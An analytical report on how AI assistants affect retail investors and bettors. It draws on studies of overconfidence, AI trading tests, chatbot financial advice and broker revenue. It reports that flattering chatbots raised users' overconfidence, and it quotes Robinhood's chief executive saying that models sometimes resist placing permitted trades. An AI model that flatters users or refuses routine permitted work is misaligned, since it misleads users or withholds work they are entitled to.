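The closest precedent for AI assistants is the arrival of online trading. Corrigan (1999) wrote in *Is Online Trading Dangerous to Your Wealth?*, a column for The Motley Fool, that private investors had "nearly instant access to information once available only to professionals" and that the web had "empowered us all". Robinhood and FanDuel now promote AI in much the same words.

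*Online Investors* (Barber and Odean, 2002) followed 1,607 people who switched from phone to online trading in the early 1990s. Most were experienced investors, and young, active men with high incomes were especially likely to switch. Corrigan gives the following averages from an earlier version of the study.

| | Before going online | After going online |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | 70% | 96% |
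| Cost of buying and later selling | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Annual return compared with the market, before costs | +4.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Annual return compared with the market, after costs | +2.4 points | −3.5 points |

Each trade became cheaper, but the investors traded so much more that costs reduced their returns by 2.3 points a year, up from 1.8. Most of the decline, however, appears in returns before costs, and some of it probably occurred because their earlier returns had been partly luck. The investors' good early results came from shares they already held at the start of each year, and their trades added essentially nothing. People who switch to online trading after a good run would often do worse next even if they had kept trading by phone.

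Barber and Odean therefore compared the online investors with investors who had accounts of similar size and kept trading by phone. *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* reports that the online investors' net performance worsened by 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points a month relative to this group. That is roughly 2.5 to 3 points a year, about half of the 5.9-point fall in the table. The results were much the same when the comparison was with households that had earned similar returns in the year before the switch, so a lucky run can't be the whole explanation.

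The typical investor's turnover rose only slightly. A quarter of the households raised theirs by at least 35%, and a tenth by at least 109%. That tenth accounted for much of the overall increase, so most households' turnover rose by less than the average.

Lower costs and faster trading might explain why someone trades more, but not why their results get worse. Barber and Odean attribute the change in investors who went online to overconfidence, which past success and the illusions of knowledge and control had increased. But these investors chose to go online, and some may have done so because they already planned to trade more. Customers who open accounts for AI agents also choose to do so, so a simple before-and-after comparison of their results would have the same weakness. Few people who try online trading seem to go back. NBER's *Internet Access Increases Stock Trading* reports that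 in a study of retirement savers by Choi, Laibson and Metrick, 88% of those who traded online once also made their next trade online.

### What sports bettors expect to win

Unlike these two studies, a field experiment by Brown, Grasley and Guido measured confidence directly. They describe it in Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026). They used online advertisements to recruit 444 Americans who had bet at least $100 on sport in the previous month. With the participants' consent, they collected sportsbook transaction histories and compared predicted winnings with actual results.

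The bettors expected to roughly break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar staked. At that rate, someone who bets $100 a week loses $390 a year.

The gap was widest among people who put most of their money on parlays. They predicted slight losses but lost about as much as sportsbooks typically make on these bets. In the few states that publish separate figures, parlays bring in 60% to 75% of sportsbooks' revenue from 25% to 35% of the money staked, so the house edge on them must be several times the edge on other bets.

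Brown and colleagues also measured self-control. One in five participants said they bet too much. To find out how much participants wanted to cut down, the researchers paid them for each dollar less they bet and measured how much they valued this incentive. The average bettor would have paid 0.7 cents to bet one dollar less. Bettors were overoptimistic by about ten times as much, 7 cents per dollar. A few people may still have a serious addiction, but for the group as a whole, overoptimism mattered more than poor self-control.

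The two common tools for safer gambling did little about either problem. Sportsbooks let customers limit their own betting, but participants mostly didn't want limits because they were unsure how much they would want to bet in future weeks. Sportsbooks also show customers their past wins and losses, but participants already remembered their losses and thought the future would be different.

An assistant that only recites a user's past results would probably fail for the same reason. To succeed, an assistant would have to change what the user expects from the next bet. But the people studied were regular bettors who agreed to share their records, and occasional bettors may know less about their own losses.

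### Accepting an AI's answer

Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that nearly half used AI in their investing. The broadest evidence on how AI advice affects people's judgement, however, comes from outside finance.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave with 1,372 people. Participants took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers varied whether its answers were right. Accurate advice improved scores, while faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people without an assistant. Consulting the AI raised people's confidence even when the AI led them to the wrong answer.

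Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' mathematics, contrasts it with offloading, in which a person hands over a narrow task but stays in charge of the problem. A bettor who asks an assistant to convert odds into a break-even rate is offloading, while one who asks which team to back and bets on it without further thought is surrendering.

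*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped working with it. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

A trader who can't tell whether a price is too high or too low should usually not trade. AI advice may make it harder to hold back by making people less willing to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this reluctance even when the advice was wrong and the participants were paid for accuracy.

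Flattery from an assistant could add to users' overconfidence. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political topics with chatbots. After short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them, participants were more certain of their views and rated themselves further above average on desirable traits. An investor who asks a similar chatbot to assess a favourite share might also become more certain, but the study did not test this.

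It is hard to know how far these results carry over to trading. People risking their own savings may check an answer more carefully than people doing puzzles. But a puzzle has a correct answer that can expose a mistake, whereas luck often makes good bets lose and bad ones win. A trader could therefore follow poor advice for months before noticing.

### Experiments with investors

Investment experiments confirm that people act on AI advice, including bad advice. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes a trial for the Ontario Securities Commission in which 7,771 Canadians divided an imaginary $20,000 between shares, bonds and cash. A questionnaire first classed each person as a conservative, balanced or growth investor. Most then received a suggestion from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. The suggestion either suited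 their profile or clearly didn't.

Conservative investors who received no suggestion put 35% of the money in shares. Sound advice to put in 20% lowered the figure to 28%, and unsound advice to put in 75% raised it to 45%. On average, the unsound advice moved them a quarter of the way towards its target and put an extra $2,000 at risk. These figures combine advice from an AI, a human, and a human with an AI tool. People followed the AI about as closely as the human. They followed the human with an AI tool slightly more closely, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

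The trial measured reliance but not confidence. *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability* (Croom, 2025) also measured confidence. In the first of its three experiments, 264 accounting students read two companies' earnings reports and answered questions about them. Some could question a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Others saw the same information as fixed text, and a third group had no AI. Afterwards, the students rated how well they could answer such questions without help and took a ten-question quiz on the two companies.

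| Help with the reports | Self-rated ability (1 to 11) | Quiz score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 6.69 | 6.05 |
| The same information as fixed text | 6.22 | 6.65 |
| No AI | 6.11 | 4.62 |

Both groups with AI learned much more than the group without it. The students who chatted learned less than those who read the fixed text, but rated themselves higher. Croom's explanation is that a conversation gives users a sense of control over the answers, so they credit themselves with some of the tool's ability.

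In a second experiment, 120 students all typed questions, but half used a slower, less conversational version. The gap in self-ratings was similar. The third experiment involved 389 people who had invested in shares. When the questions were complex, those who used the chatbot felt better able to evaluate the company as an investment, rating themselves 8.48 out of 11, compared with 7.89 for those who read fixed text. The chatbot had no such effect when the questions were simple.

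The effects are small, around half a point on an 11-point scale. The difference between chatbot and fixed text in the first experiment is statistically significant only because Croom tested for a change in one direction, and the difference in the second narrowly misses significance even by that test. Croom also predicted that the chatbot would raise willingness to invest by a larger amount when the questions were complex, but it didn't. A further analysis found an indirect link, in which the chatbot raised self-rated ability and people with higher self-ratings were more willing to invest, but this is weaker evidence than a direct effect.

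Nobody in these experiments traded with real money. *Strategic Complexity and Behavioral Distortion* (2025) predicts that people who feel more capable with a chatbot will move on to complicated options strategies, but it has no data to test this. Its review of more than 120 papers found almost nothing on how chatbots affect private investors' psychology and choice of strategy. Studies of trading volume during ChatGPT outages are closer to real markets, but they measure trading activity, not confidence.

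### Could an assistant make people less confident?

Several of these findings suggest that an assistant could reduce overconfidence. If people's confidence follows the AI's, an assistant that expresses doubt should make its users more doubtful. In the Ontario trial, sound advice led conservative investors to hold fewer shares. Better information can also help without advice. Investors' overconfidence fell after companies began publishing reports on EDGAR, the American regulator's free online archive. But the kind of information matters, because in another experiment access to large amounts of past price data made people more overconfident.

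An assistant could also apply base rates, meaning how common something is in the whole group. Suppose one bettor in twenty is skilled enough to win 55% of bets at standard odds, and the rest win 50%. A user who has won 55 of the last 100 bets might feel sure that they are skilled. But a skilled bettor is only about 1.65 times as likely as an unskilled one to produce exactly that record, so the chance that this user is skilled rises from 5% to only about 8%. An assistant could instantly do this calculation, which few people would do for themselves.

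It is less certain that the user would believe the answer. The bettors in the Stanford study knew they had lost and still expected to do better, so they might also see themselves as exceptions to a base rate. A warning about the price of a specific bet may work better, because parlay bettors in particular seem not to know what they are paying. For instance, before a user places a $10 parlay on four coin tosses, the assistant could point out that it returns $8.30 on average.

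Chatting might itself undo some of the benefit of a warning, since Croom's chatbot left people more confident than fixed text with the same information did. None of these experiments gave traders or bettors an assistant that stated base rates, so the net effect is unknown. Such warnings also depend on accurate probabilities. An assistant that puts a parlay's chance of winning at 10% when it is really 6% could make a losing bet look like a good one.

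## How good the assistants' advice is

An assistant can give good financial advice even if it trades poorly. Sound advice for a household is mostly what textbooks have recommended for decades, such as keeping cash for emergencies and owning a broad range of shares, fitted to the user's circumstances. Beating a market or a bookmaker requires knowing something that the price doesn't already reflect. The evidence that AI advises well is considerably better than the evidence that it has the trading edge some companies advertise.

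### Tests on past prices

The cheapest way to test a trading strategy is a backtest, which applies the strategy to historical prices and calculates what it would have earned. Backtests are easy to get wrong, and the usual mistakes make the strategy look better than it is.

Survivorship bias arises when a test leaves out companies that failed. Suppose ten companies are listed on the stock market in 2004. Two go bankrupt and the other eight double in value. Someone who put the same amount into each of the ten gained 60%, but a researcher who tests only companies that still exist will find a gain of 100%.

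Look-ahead bias means using information that nobody had at the time. Language models have a version of it that is very hard to remove. A model trained on text written up to 2024 was trained on accounts of Nvidia's rise and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Instructing it to trade as if it were 2021 doesn't remove that information.

Data-snooping bias comes from trying many strategies on the same prices and reporting the best. If a researcher tests 100 worthless strategies, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about five will look good. This can happen without dishonesty, because twenty researchers could each test five of the strategies and publish the ones that look good.

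In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these biases as far as possible. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) They listed nine earlier AI trading systems, none of which had a published test longer than two years. One test covered three shares for three months.

The team first reran a system called FinMem over the same six months its developers had used to test it, from October 2022 to April 2023. The developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares. In the rerun, FinMem gained 20% with the AI model GPT-4o-mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. Both results were still good, since Tesla's shares fell 20% over the period. On Microsoft, however, an investor who bought and held the shares would have gained 21%, while FinMem gained 13% with GPT-4o and lost 7% with GPT-4o-mini.

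The main test covered 2004 to 2024. At regular intervals, the researchers drew a new set of shares from the companies in the S&P 500 at that date, including some that later left the stock market. FinMem and a second system, FinAgent, then decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold each share. The table compares them with holding the same shares throughout and with ARIMA, a statistical forecasting method decades older than language models. The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk, calculated as the return above a safe interest rate divided by how much the returns fluctuate.

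| Strategy | Annual return, random shares | Sharpe ratio, random shares | Annual return, recent winners | Sharpe ratio, recent winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent's 14% return on shares that had recently risen is the best in the table, but its Sharpe ratio is about a quarter of what buying and holding achieved. The researchers also estimated its alpha, the part of the return that exposure to the market doesn't explain, at 6.6 percentage points a year. That is large, but a strategy with no skill would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 35% of the time. None of the alphas they measured was statistically distinguishable from zero.

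Both systems were also too cautious in years when the S&P 500 rose by 20% or more, missing much of the gain, and took too much risk in years when it fell by 20% or more. In those falling years, FinMem had a Sharpe ratio of −0.97, compared with −0.28 for buying and holding. It also traded far more than FinAgent, and its commissions were five to nine times as high relative to its trading.

These systems ran on models that are now several generations old, so their results don't establish what current models can do. In Money.ca's *Can AI tools beat a buy-and-hold strategy?*, Cucuringu calls it "a big misconception that better models automatically translate into better trading performance". His team found that larger models didn't reliably beat smaller ones, but comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence about models released two years later. However, the test favored the AI, because the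 models had probably been trained on text about much of the period they were trading in, and the results leave out the cost of running them.

Repeating the test with this year's models wouldn't help much, because their training data includes even more about 2004 to 2024. A new model can only be tested cleanly on future prices.

### Tests on prices nobody has seen

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan began such a test in August 2025 for *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026). Every day they ask chatbots for investment help, in roughly the words a private investor would use. In some prompts they ask for a portfolio of shares that will beat a market index over the next year, and in others they ask the chatbot to actively manage an existing portfolio. The models include Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two versions of ChatGPT.

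The chatbots mostly chose big technology companies that were already in the news. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports that one version of ChatGPT held about 20 investments and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. Gemini's typical portfolio held only four or five stocks. Chipmakers made up about 41% of the money across the portfolios, and the chosen companies had received nearly ten times the news coverage of the average company.

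Over six months, these portfolios beat the S&P 500 by about 1.7 percentage points, according to a summary of *AI Managed Household Portfolios*. The lead is statistically significant, but it isn't evidence of skill, because a portfolio can also beat a rising market by taking more risk. When the researchers set no limit on risk, the average portfolio had a beta of 1.6, meaning that it tended to move 1.6% for each 1% move in the market. Such a portfolio should gain about 16% when the market rises 10% and lose about 16% when it falls 10%. The researchers therefore compared each share with companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance, and the lead shrank to about 0.6 points, which could easily be luck.

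A user who follows this advice gets something close to a technology fund, but with fewer companies and therefore more risk from any one of them.

The assistants traded their actively managed portfolios heavily. ChatGPT 5.0 replaced about 3% of its portfolio each day and Claude about 9%. At those rates, ChatGPT would replace its whole portfolio about 8 times a year and Claude about 23 times, whereas the online investors Barber and Odean studied in the 1990s did so about once. At the 0.2% spread from the earlier example, Claude's trading would cost 4.6% of the account a year, though the real figure would be lower because these shares are heavily traded. The summary also gives implied holding periods of 1.3 days for Claude and 5.1 days for Gemini. Claude's figure doesn't match its turnover, since a portfolio that changes by 9% a day takes about 11 trading days to replace. By either measure,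 Claude was trading like a speculator, and there is no sign that this improved the results.

The study so far covers one rather unusual period for technology shares and uses hypothetical portfolios, and the researchers call it preliminary. Some trading contests have used real money. In the best known, Alpha Arena, the start-up Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade leveraged crypto contracts in October and November 2025. After about two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained roughly 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had lost between about 30% and just over 60%. With only one account per model and two weeks of trading, the winner may simply have been the luckiest. The losses are more informative, because they show that a capable model with access to leverage can lose more than half its account in two weeks.

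### The Claude Portfolio

*Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026) describes a portfolio of AI stock picks that launched in March 2026 with $50,000 and aimed to beat the S&P 500. Anyone could copy its trades through an app called Autopilot. By 4 August the portfolio had gained 19.0%, compared with 12.2% for the index, and by 4 September it was up 31.1%.

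In the Claude Portfolio, Claude supplied research and ideas, while the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira and his team set the strategy and risk limits and controlled the investment process. The portfolio therefore doesn't test Claude trading alone. If it does well, readers can't tell from the published returns how much is due to Claude, the professor, the kind of shares they chose or luck. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had no part in the portfolio.

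The portfolio's return rose from 19.0% to 31.1% in a month, which means the portfolio grew by about 10% in that month and suggests a lot of risk. An investor comparing it with the S&P 500 would want to adjust for risk as Carlin and colleagues did, since that adjustment removed most of the lead in their study. Six months is also far too short to show skill.

Lopez-Lira's firm, AI Finance Labs, runs seven AI portfolios on Autopilot, and by July nearly 52,000 people had put about $200 million into them. If each portfolio had an even chance of beating the index, three or four of the seven would normally be ahead. Journalists and new customers tend to find the ones that are ahead. In May, the DeepSeek portfolio reported a return of 76%, against 27% for the S&P 500 over the same period. An investor who chooses among the portfolios by past return is data-snooping, like a researcher who reports the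 best of many backtests.

People who copied the portfolio also earned less than the headline figure unless they joined at the start. The portfolio had attracted about $27 million before the August report, and a month later it held about $49.4 million. The month's gain would account for less than $3 million of the increase. Most of the rest must have come from people who joined too late to share in the 19% gain.

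### Why a good forecast may not pay

In a game run by the investment firm Elm Wealth (2026), players bet on past market moves after seeing the next day's front page of *The Wall Street Journal*. Players who stood to win real money only broke even on average, and about one in six went bust. They weren't very good at guessing the market's direction, and they were worse at deciding how much to bet. Five very successful professional traders did pretty well. Elm Wealth later gave the game to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and Fortune (2026) called the outcome "a mixed answer" on whether AI is a reliable investor.

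An assistant that only supplies forecasts leaves the user to decide how much to bet, and betting too much can lose money even when the forecasts are good. Suppose a bettor starts with $1,000 and wins 55 of 100 bets at even odds, which is an excellent record. Staking 10% of the account each time leaves the bettor with about $1,650, while staking half each time leaves 14 cents.

Forecasting contests measure accuracy separately from bet size. Most use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores zero. In October 2025, on an ongoing test called ForecastBench, a group of exceptionally accurate human forecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. The test's organisers projected from past progress that AI would match the human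 group around the end of 2026.

A trader has to beat the market price, which is harder than beating one expert. The price on a prediction market combines the bets of many people, including some of the best forecasters, and by now the bets of a lot of software. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and an agent estimates the probability at 46%. The contract appears to be underpriced by 6 cents, but the price is also evidence about the probability. If the agent's forecasts are as accurate as the market's, and their errors are unrelated, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 43%. The expected profit is then 3 cents per contract, or 1.3 cents after a fee of 1.7 cents under the Kalshi formula described earlier.

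If the agent's typical error is twice the market's, its estimate should get only a fifth of the weight, like the share trader's research in the earlier example. The best estimate is then 41.2%, and the buyer loses about half a cent after the fee. If the agent also reads the same news as everyone else and repeats some of the market's mistakes, its disagreement with the price is even weaker evidence that the price is wrong.

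An agent that searches for bargains can also mistake its own errors for bargains. Suppose it examines 1,000 contracts that are all priced exactly right, and its estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points. By chance, about 23 contracts will look at least 10 points too cheap. If the agent buys only the most obvious bargains, it will buy those 23, all because of errors in its estimates. Giving it more markets to search makes the problem worse, unless its estimates are better than the prices.

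Sports bettors face the same difficulty with the bookmaker's odds. The quarterback statistics an assistant retrieves were already available to the sportsbook when it set the odds. Even a bettor who finds an advantage may not be able to use it for long, since many sportsbooks limit how much customers who keep winning can bet.

Professional investors can lose the advantage they gain from AI. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Chen, Sialm and Xu, who classified 7,896 American hedge funds by whether they used AI to predict prices and generate trades. Before 2017, the funds that did earned about half a percentage point a month more than the others. In later years the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for early adopters.

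The AI hedge funds probably lost their edge because competitors of many kinds found the same opportunities and traded on them until they disappeared. AI funds all making the same trades can't be the whole explanation, because their returns moved together less than those of other funds. Whatever the cause, these funds couldn't keep their edge even with specialist staff, so it would be surprising if a $10 monthly app that sells the same data to every subscriber gave its users a lasting one.

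AI may still help private investors by making them better informed. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study of trading around earnings calls, where companies discuss their quarterly results. A transcript runs to about 7,000 words, and few private investors read one. The researchers had ChatGPT rate the tone of 19 years of calls. Sophisticated professionals were already trading in line with these ratings long before ChatGPT existed. Private investors began to do so soon after its release in November 2022 and largely stopped during its outages, which is good evidence that ChatGPT was the cause.

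In the same study, ChatGPT's ratings also predicted later returns better than those of an older tool that many institutions used. That finding deserves some caution because ChatGPT may have been trained on text written after many of those calls, which could have shown how the companies fared. Private investors who now understand an earnings call as well as professionals do have removed a disadvantage, but they would need to understand it better or sooner than the professionals to make money from it.

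### Advice for households

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on questions such as how much to save, and compared their answers with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of personal finance. Under this theory, people should save while they earn well so that they can keep up their standard of living in retirement or after losing a job. They should also invest in a broad range of shares, and generally hold fewer of them as they get older.

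The researchers surveyed about 1,000 American adults and asked each to write three messages to a chatbot. One described the person's finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 working lives. For each year of a simulated life, a program picked messages from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, inserted the simulated person's figures and sent them to GPT-5.2. A second AI model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then applied a year of pay rises, job losses and market returns, and repeated the process with the new balances.

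The advice was sensible. More than 99% of the simulated people invested in shares, putting in about 65% of their money on average and less after the age of 45. Nearly all of it was in diversified funds, with at most a few percent each in individual shares, gold and crypto. People who followed the advice typically reached retirement with over $1 million. GPT-5.2 also raised important matters that users hadn't asked about. Only 6% of the respondents mentioned having cash within reach, but 83% of the replies did, usually by recommending an emergency fund.

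This seems to contradict Carlin and colleagues, whose chatbots put a fifth of a portfolio in Nvidia. The models were different, but the questions probably explain more of the discrepancy. Carlin's team asked for shares that would beat the market, while most people in the survey wanted to know how to manage their money. Chatbots are trained on text about both topics and tend to answer the question they are given. Starting with a question about which share will double therefore steers the conversation away from the advice that would help most.

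GPT-5.2 did less well on finer points. It relied on rules of thumb and adjusted too little when circumstances changed. It had simulated people cut spending too sharply when they lost their jobs, even if they had savings to draw on, and spend too little in retirement. It also let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them to their intended mix. The researchers then tried a long, expert prompt that set out the person's finances in full, stated the expected returns and asked for professional advice. Spending became steadier, but the rebalancing didn't improve.

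The simulation shows what would happen if people followed the advice exactly for decades, which few people would. Its results also depend on how the second model turned the advice into numbers. In the paper's worked example, the advice to a 22-year-old earning $29,480 is to build an emergency fund first and save 15% to 30% of income, though "even $50–$200/mo is fine". The second model used the midpoint of the percentages, which gave savings of about $553 a month, and put $5,633 of the year's $6,633 into shares. Someone who followed the reply as written would probably have saved less and put more of it in a savings account. If many replies were converted this way, the simulated fortunes are too large, though the advice to diversify would be just as sound.

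### Different users, different advice

When Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with messages from particular groups, wealth at retirement was about 5% higher with messages written by men, by people who knew more about finance, or by people who had used AI for financial advice before. According to MIT Sloan, women and people with less financial knowledge would have about $50,000 less by the age of 60. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people who knew less about finance told the chatbot less about their situation, so its advice to them was less personal.

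To find out why men and women received different recommendations, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a label at random, such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in recommended shareholdings came from men and women asking different questions. The remaining third came from the model giving different advice on the same question depending on the label.

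If women asked for safer investments because they wanted them, a lower shareholding may be the right advice, even though it leads to less wealth on average. It is harder to defend giving women different advice only because the prompt says "woman". In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) changed only "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 models from five companies, and the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less in share funds. The gap appeared across companies and in both older and newer models, and it shrank but didn't vanish when the prompt gave more information about the investor. A gap of 1.8 points is trivial for one person in one year, but it adds up over a working life, and millions of people may be asking the same few models.

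Human advisers have similar biases and charge more. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* reports a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine AI models assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models recommended more cautious portfolios than the professionals did, but the caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. After 20 years, a client who had put in £100,000 could have as much as £42,000 less because of it.

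However, the professionals' fees offset much of their advantage. For example, £100,000 growing at 6% a year becomes about £321,000 after 20 years, but only about £265,000 if an adviser charges 1% a year, a difference of about £55,000. For many people, a free chatbot whose advice is slightly too cautious could therefore be as good as a paid adviser without that fault. Most people with small savings have never had an adviser, so even mediocre advice may be an improvement for them.

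### What robo-advisers achieved

Automated advice is older than chatbots. A robo-adviser is software that applies fixed rules to a customer's stated aims and risk tolerance to propose or manage a diversified portfolio. Choukhmane and colleagues cite several studies in which robo-advisers helped people make better financial decisions.

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019) by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi followed customers of an Indian broker who adopted a robo-adviser. The tool mainly helped customers who had held only a few different shares. Their portfolios became more diversified and less volatile, and they earned better returns. Customers who were already well diversified gained less and traded more. In both groups, the tool reduced common mistakes, such as buying shares because they had recently risen.

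This supports the idea that software can help people who start from a bad position, mostly by diversifying their investments. It is less clear how much of this benefit a chatbot would provide. A robo-adviser gives the same portfolio to two customers who give the same answers, whereas a chatbot's advice can change with the wording of a question. Many robo-advisers also carry out the plan themselves. A person who gets good advice from a chatbot has to keep following it and resist other tempting ideas, which the same chatbot will also discuss.

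Letting a chatbot control the account doesn't guarantee discipline either. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had copies of 14 leading AI models trade with one another in simulated markets, where the share had a known value based on its average dividend and the interest on cash. Like many human investors, the models tended to sell shares that had risen and keep those that had fallen, and they predicted that recent price movements would continue. They acted on their predictions more consistently than human investors do, so a mistaken prediction was more likely to lead to a trade.

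The researchers could change this behaviour through prompts. Telling the models to resist particular biases made price bubbles smaller, and encouraging those biases made the bubbles larger. Markets made up entirely of AI traders are artificial, but the result suggests that the same model can trade more carefully or more recklessly depending on who writes its instructions.

### Cautious models on trading apps

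Robinhood now treats the models' caution as a problem to fix. In Robinhood's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), an analyst asked how customers who used the first version of agentic trading were performing. Tenev, the chief executive, replied that trading volumes were growing and that some customers had built sophisticated options strategies, but he gave no figure for customers' returns.

Tenev then said the "friction" came from the technical skill needed to link an outside agent and from the models not being used to trading. "Sometimes they'll fight you", he said, and respond with something like "I don't know, I don't really want to trade", so the customer has to work hard to get the trade done. Robinhood was working on both problems. Roberts reported that the in-app agents it announced two months later still run on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

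Tenev has a point if the customer has already decided to buy $200 of an index fund. A model's reluctance to place that routine order is annoying and may delay an investment that would do the customer good. But his remark also covers bets on options expiring tomorrow, where the same reluctance may be especially valuable advice. General chatbots presumably learned this reluctance from the same books and articles that recommend emergency funds and index funds.

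In the King's Business School study, most models were too cautious about how much a long-term investor should hold in shares. In the tests of active trading, they traded often without reliable gains. Using the same level of caution for both would therefore be a poor solution. A better assistant would be more willing to recommend holding a broad fund for 20 years and would do more to discourage short-term trading. If a company removes the models' resistance to trading in general, the assistant will be easier to use for both purposes, but only the long-term investor is likely to be better off.

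## How providers earn money and whether assistants raise activity

Robinhood earns most of its revenue from customers' trades, so it has a commercial reason to want assistants that argue less with customers. Other providers earn money in other ways, so they have different reasons to want an assistant that keeps users active.

| Provider | Gains if users trade or bet more? | Gains if users lose more? | Gains if users stay longer? |
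|---|---|---|---|
| Broker paid per trade | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if they keep trading |
| Sportsbook | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they keep betting |
| Exchange that charges fees | Yes | Not directly | Yes, if they keep trading |
| Seller of subscriptions | No | No, since losers may cancel | Yes |
| Seller of model usage | Only if trading uses the model more | No | Yes |

A provider's bad incentive doesn't prove that its product is harmful. Researchers have to measure whether assistants make people trade more and whether the extra trades benefit them.

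### Robinhood's third quarter

Robinhood charges no commission on American shares. It sends customers' orders to market makers, which fill them and pay Robinhood for the business, an arrangement called payment for order flow. Market makers can afford to pay because they earn the spread, and they like orders from private investors because few of those investors know more about a share than the market makers do. Robinhood earns this payment on both purchases and sales, whether the customer gains or loses.

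The table uses EconoTimes' figures for July to September 2026. The last two rows are what remains after subtracting the published items.

| Source of revenue | Amount | Share of total | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | $399 million | 28% | +31% |
| Event contracts | $173 million | 12% | More than sixfold |
| Shares | $121 million | 8% | +41% |
| Crypto | $120 million | 8% | −55% |
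| Other transactions | $54 million | 4% | – |
| Interest, subscriptions and other | $557 million | 39% | – |

Transactions brought in $867 million of Robinhood's $1.424 billion in revenue, or 61%. A year earlier, they brought in $730 million of $1.27 billion, so transactions account for about nine-tenths of the revenue growth. Robinhood earned more than three times as much from options as from shares, although a typical customer has a better chance of making money on shares.

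Some of the other 39% also depends on trading, because it includes interest on margin loans, which pay for leveraged positions. It also includes subscriptions to Robinhood Gold, which has 5.2 million members among the 28.7 million customers with money in their accounts (Pawar, 2026, *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings*).

At its third-quarter rate, Robinhood earns transaction revenue equal to about 0.9% of its customers' $396 billion in assets each year. An investor who buys an index fund and holds it for 20 years generates almost none of this revenue after the first purchase. Advice to buy and hold, which would help most customers, is therefore among the least profitable for the broker.

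Robinhood also needs more trading volume than before to earn the same amount. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call, reports that share trading and options trading each grew by about 50% in a year, while revenue from each grew more slowly.

Robinhood doesn't collect what its customers lose on shares, and a customer with an empty account can't trade, so its ideal customer trades often for many years. A CFD broker that takes the other side of its customers' trades and doesn't offset the risk elsewhere keeps what they lose, much like a sportsbook.

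AI agents still manage too little money to have had much effect on these figures. According to the same transcript, agentic accounts held just over $250 million in late October, less than 0.1% of the assets on the platform. *Robinhood's quarterly profit falls as softer crypto activity outweighs robust trading*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, links the quarter's busy trading to tension in the Middle East. But Tenev told investors that use of the agents and trading through them were both accelerating.

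### Sportsbooks, exchanges and subscriptions

A sportsbook's revenue is the amount its customers stake multiplied by the share it keeps, so it can earn more without customers betting more. A customer who stakes $1,000 a year on single bets with a 50% chance of winning, at standard odds, loses about $45 on average. A customer who stakes the same amount on parlays of four such bets loses about $170. An assistant that persuaded the second customer to switch to single bets would reduce the sportsbook's revenue by about $125 a year. The sportsbook does have some reason to keep losses bearable, because customers who lose everything stop betting.

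Kalshi earns the same fee whoever wins. It charges for each trade, so a user who sells and buys again whenever the price moves keeps paying, instead of paying once to buy a contract and hold it until the event.

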